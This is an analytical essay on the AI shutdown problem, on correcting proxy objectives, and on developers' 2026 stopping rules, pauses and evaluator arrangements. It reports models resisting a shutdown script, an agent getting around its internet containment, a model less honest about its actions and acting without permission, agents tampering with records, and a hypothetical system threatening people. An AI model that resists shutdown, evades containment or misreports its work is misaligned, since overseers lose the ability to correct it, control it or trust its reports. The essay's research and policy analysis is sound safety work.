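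*The Law of Stop* discusses a system whose main goal is to shut itself down. A weak system cannot reach that goal, so it does the useful work that people assign it as a secondary objective. A system strong enough to defeat its containment would shut itself down. This would protect people only if developers then stopped building stronger systems, which no engineer can ensure. Such a system might also threaten people to make them shut it down.

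### Does a request change what the system wants?

Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem shows that shutdown is difficult in the cases that matter. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a system might prefer to keep working but still prefer to stop when asked. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen, and a system that cares about people's wishes would also count disobeying them as bad in itself. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects such a system to resist must explain why it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

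This is a reasonable requirement for systems whose objectives give some weight to people's wishes. It is less reassuring when the objective leaves those wishes out or the system has become certain what they are.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to continue in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that this instruction took priority over every other. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining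 how to shut down.

Thorstad concludes that most of these results are evidence against widespread resistance, and that people should make shutdown requests clear. No shutdown in these tests was needed to prevent harm, so the tests cannot show what a model would do during a catastrophe. Still, clear instructions affected o3 far more in these tests than METR's requests not to cheat did.

### Replacing the objective step by step

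If a system accepts correction, people don't need a perfect objective at the start. They can give the system a rough one, watch what happens, and replace the objective before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this is safe in their model of a world with limited resources. In the model, people check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the system a new proxy objective or switch it off.

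Regular checks alone do not guarantee that people will be better off. In the worst case, the system slightly raises an attribute its objective includes while destroying a huge amount of something the objective omits. On the recommendation website, it might gain 0.001 units of revenue a day and lose 1,000 units of well-being. The proxy would still rise, but utility would collapse before the first check. With a system like this, the best outcome people can guarantee is zero gain, by switching it off immediately.

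Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which may reduce diversity or well-being only as far as needed to raise revenue or engagement quality. People can then choose a proxy that is safe for the near future by building it from the attributes with the highest sensitivity (utility gained relative to resources used). At the website's starting point, these are revenue and engagement quality. As long as the world stays close enough to its present state, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.

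How often people must revise the proxy depends on how fast the system changes the world. The condition is

speed of change × time between revisions < distance over which the present proxy is safe

Distance here is the straight-line distance between states, with each attribute as one dimension. On the path described earlier, the website travels about 3.3 units from its start to the best state, where utility is 20, and about 11 units in total to the end, where utility is 14.1. If the designers check the system weekly, it can pass the best state by at most the distance it moves in a week. This limit expresses Wiener's warning about fast machines as an inequality. At 0.1 units a day, the limit is 0.7 units, which lowers utility by about 0.05. At two units a day, the system can cover the whole path in six days, and the designers find the damage at their first check.

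Even a slow and efficient system may not reach the best state. If people can count only two attributes, improvement is guaranteed only until the three most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Suppose three attributes are at 3.46 and well-being is at 8, for a utility of 18.4. People would gain if the system took resources from well-being to raise two of the other attributes. But it might take resources from the third instead, which would lower utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee the best state only if the system also holds every uncounted attribute constant.

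Their result also requires that the system never interfere when people change its proxy objective, and they cite the off-switch game on this point. People can correct a wrong objective by revising it repeatedly, but doing so does not ensure that the system will allow the revisions.

### Can people measure what they could not specify?

Neth raises a more basic objection. To choose each new proxy, people must know how much a change in each attribute would affect utility, including the attributes they left out because they couldn't measure them. If they could measure community well-being and its effect on utility every week, they could have included well-being in the objective from the start.

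Neth suggests a less demanding version. People use the best proxy they can construct, stop the system when things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether life is improving, not by how much or why. This is more realistic because people can often tell that a website has become unpleasant without being able to define a good one. But the method doesn't guarantee that they reach the best state, or even that they end up better off than when they started, because utility may fall from the first day. It also requires a system that lets people switch it off. Neth thinks building one is arguably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state.

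Harm may also take time to appear. If the slow website's effects on its users become visible only after 30 days, its designers may let it travel 3.7 units past the best state before they react, lowering utility to about 18.6. A delay in noticing harm is as bad as the same delay in responding to it, so a system has to move more slowly when its effects take longer to show. Neth also points out that things can get worse for reasons unrelated to the system. If a recession begins in the month that the website changes its ranking, the designers will find it hard to tell which one made people unhappy.

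## What would have to be in place before such a system is run?

People who plan to correct an objective by watching its results need to know in advance what they will watch, what would make them stop the system, and whether they can stop it. Wiener's factory owner had settled none of this. He could start again, this time assuming that the number of bottles is only roughly what he wants, and draw up a plan before he switches on the control program.

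### Six requirements

1. *A sign of harm that does not depend on the proxy.* The bottle count keeps rising while the business fails, so the owner has to look at something else, such as unsold stock or the fish in the river. He must also keep this sign out of the objective. If he rewards the program for low stock, it may smash bottles, and the stock figure will no longer warn him.

2. *A stopping rule fixed beforehand.* The factory might stop when unsold stock exceeds two months' sales. The rule has to name the reading, the person who acts on it, and what happens if that person does nothing. Without a rule, the owner will have to weigh a doubtful warning against record output.

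3. *A means of stopping that the system cannot affect.* A program that makes more bottles by staying on has a reason to interfere with the switch, and no known design reliably removes that reason. The switch must therefore work without the program's cooperation, and must also stop any other programs it has started. The records need the same protection, since an owner who reads altered stock figures won't reach for the switch.

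4. *Approval for irreversible acts.* Stopping the factory ends the pollution but doesn't bring back an extinct species of fish. For acts like that, a person has to agree first. There must be few enough of them to study: someone who spends ten minutes on each can judge 48 in an eight-hour day, but not 5,000. The reviewer also has to see how acts combine, because two harmless orders of chemicals can make an explosive.

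5. *A pace people can follow.* The program must not change the factory faster than the owner can notice harm, decide and act, counting any delay before the harm shows.

6. *A legitimate way to revise the objective.* After a stop, somebody has to choose the next objective, and the owner, his workers and the anglers downstream will weigh profit, rest and clean water differently. If the owner alone decides, the corrected program may serve him better and everyone else worse. If nobody has the authority to decide, the factory may simply restart with the old objective.

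Some of these parts can't be added later. For example, an owner who never tested the river before the factory opened can't tell what the factory did to it. People also find it harder to stop once they have a deadline. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two employees who warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. (OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously.) If a rule had been agreed earlier, the employees could have cited it as well as their own worry. But the rule might have been a bad one, so a plan also needs a way to change its rules that does not depend on whoever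 is in a hurry.

### Does optimisation itself need a limit?

A stopping rule can only be as reliable as the sign of harm that triggers it. Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot rely on finding the point where optimisation becomes dangerous before they reach it, so they need to limit optimisation itself.

The theorems on tails are reassuring when a measure's errors have a thinner tail than the goal, but people cannot check this if they cannot compute the goal. Maier and colleagues think such thin-tailed errors are unlikely for a system that has to satisfy people in general, because the errors can grow in any of the many directions that the measure leaves unconstrained. They call the harmful case a "plausible default". Nobody can tell in advance where harm begins or at what level of ability people lose control, so Maier and colleagues want developers to stop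 training early or to use models too small for further optimisation.

The weakest step in the argument is treating a case that nobody can exclude as a plausible default. If we don't know what the tail looks like, the harmless case is possible too. Maier and colleagues favor the harmful case because there are many unconstrained directions, but a large number of directions doesn't by itself produce a thick tail. If a hundred independent errors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, their sum could in principle reach 100, but it exceeds 30 less than once in ten million draws. A thick tail requires individual errors that can be huge, or errors that grow together. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails.

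Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports the conclusion better. If an objective omits an attribute that a system can push down to a very low minimum, that single omission can be a huge error. The more attributes an objective omits, the more likely it is that one of them has such a low minimum. However, the model covers only full optimisation.

People can sometimes locate the turning point in advance if they have some information besides the proxy. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, a curve fitted to small searches correctly predicted the results of much larger ones, and Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a safe stopping point from an upper bound on the proxy's error. The claim that nobody can locate the turning point holds where people have only the proxy, or nearly so, as with fair triage. Even then, they don't need to know it in advance if they can see the decline when it comes and undo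 it. The case for a limit is strongest when harm is irreversible or slow to appear. A small chance of such harm may be reason enough to hold back, even if harm isn't the default outcome. But there must be some reason to think the chance is more than one in a billion, because nobody can rule out a chance that small either.

Developers who don't know where the turning point is can't be sure of stopping before it. Stopping early and shrinking the model also increase two of the three errors that Maier and colleagues blame for the gap between a trained model and its objective. If developers do limit size, they should limit the model they are optimising rather than the reward model that grades it. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, larger agents gamed their proxies more, while in OpenAI's experiments, larger reward models were safer to optimise against.

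### What developers had in place by December 2026

The closest thing to the factory owner's plan is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published on 28 September. It proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines borrow the idea of a *safety case* from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

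*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account by 卜 for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. A colleague of the team that wrote the case writes a dissent pointing out possible flaws, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published the guidelines.

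The guidelines also state that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If they did, training could reward reasoning that looks innocent, and people who monitor the reasoning would lose a warning sign of harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from research to release, and recommended training frontier models without live internet access.

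OpenAI's monitoring rules from August show how hard it is to keep an AI system at a pace people can follow. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Pausing when in doubt is sensible, but 1,200 agents each taking one action every ten seconds would take 432,000 actions in the hour those two steps can take.

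In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that they rely on listing risks, and he wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. Developers who count blocked attempts learn of problems earlier and with less harm than those who wait for damage.

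OpenAI has also stopped work in practice. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, this model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. OpenAI shelved it because of tests of its conduct rather than poor task scores, which is how an independent sign of harm is meant to be used. The August and September pauses, however, followed incidents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 risk policy, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, but lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of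 its internal safety group.

Anthropic used to have something closer to a fixed stopping rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that early safety policies from leading developers set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the company's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore removes the rule in close races, when a developer is most tempted to run a doubtful system.

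In November, Anthropic announced a delay anyway, as Lotz (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's documents show the original date, and that only Anthropic decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The post still accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

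Outside evaluators could check claims like these. In September, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators as much access as employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether monitors would detect it. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they will have less access than employees, because they will get only what each evaluation needs.

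Employees can also notice harm that the scores do not show. Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising concerns, while the researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

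The table compares these measures with the six requirements, judging by what the companies have announced.

| Requirement | OpenAI's guidelines and monitoring | OpenAI's pauses and shelving | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | OpenAI's outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sign of harm | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Stopping rule fixed beforehand | Partly | No | No | No |
| Means of stopping beyond the system's reach | Partly | Partly | No | No |
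| Approval for irreversible acts | No | No | No | No |
| A pace people can follow | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Legitimate way to revise the objective | No | No | No | No |

Under the guidelines, leaders approve a training run as a whole, but not each dangerous or irreversible act within it. OpenAI tests whether models ask for permission, and GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on that test. A safeguard that relies on the model to ask will fail if the model doesn't. Keeping training off the internet prevents many dangerous acts during training, but a released model usually needs wider access to be useful.

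Company leaders currently hold the vetoes over revising the objective, although OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, in which developers would set their own rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Such laws would have more legitimacy than a company veto, but they would govern how carefully developers work and still leave the companies to choose their systems' objectives.

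Something like the limit that Maier and colleagues want is also under discussion. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they are better able to understand and monitor AI. He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*,

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone for going further, how to measure it or who would verify it.

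Perplexity may also be the wrong measure for this purpose. It mainly reflects a model's first stage of training, on text, whereas METR traced o3's cheating to rewards in later training. OpenAI hopes to build future models from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so that base model's perplexity could not be used to tell the version OpenAI rejected from the ones it hopes to release. Pachocki would use other measurements as well, and would have to rely mainly on those to detect over-optimisation.

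### Rivals, delay and learning from mistakes

Competition is the best argument against a rule that binds only one developer. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a rival's has a 10 per cent chance, and only the first system finished matters. If each developer is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 6 per cent. If the careful developer pauses alone, halving its risk but raising the rival's chance of finishing first to 80 per cent, the overall risk rises to 8.2 per cent. If both pause, halve their risks and remain equally likely to finish first, it falls to 3 per cent.

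This supports common rules, but it doesn't excuse a developer from the less burdensome requirements. OpenAI makes the same case for common rules when it complains that it paused in September without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. It estimates that its monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing for the activity it covers, which is a real burden but much smaller than a halt. The figures above also depend on the rival carrying on regardless, and outside evaluators could help each developer find out whether it does.

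Delay does harm even without a rival, since some people will die of diseases that an earlier system might have helped to cure. As a rough comparison, suppose a system would bring equal benefits every week for a century and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. Waiting six weeks gives up 6 of 5,200 weeks of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 870. Counting the lives lost in the catastrophe itself would make an even smaller reduction worthwhile. But the delay makes the system safer only if the developer uses the time to reduce the risk.

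The remaining objection is that engineers have made most technologies safe by correcting faults as they appeared. Investigators learn from each air crash, and the next aircraft is better. When people can repair the harm, this often works better than elaborate planning, because planners guess wrong. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, argues that this approach will fail once AI agents act autonomously. He wants AI companies to have the redundancy of nuclear power plants and busy airports (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023 that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive".

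Redundancy protects less against a system that looks for gaps. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in 100, and their failures are independent, only one in a million gets past all three. A system that finds a weakness they share can get through far more often. Its failures can also be harder to investigate than an air crash, because it may tamper with the records, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do.

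The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI wrote its new rules in response to its incidents, and probably nobody would have written them as well without that experience. But the company spent August strengthening its containment, and another agent got past it in September. Developers will probably have to keep learning from failures, but that is acceptable only where people can still repair the damage and stop the system that caused it.
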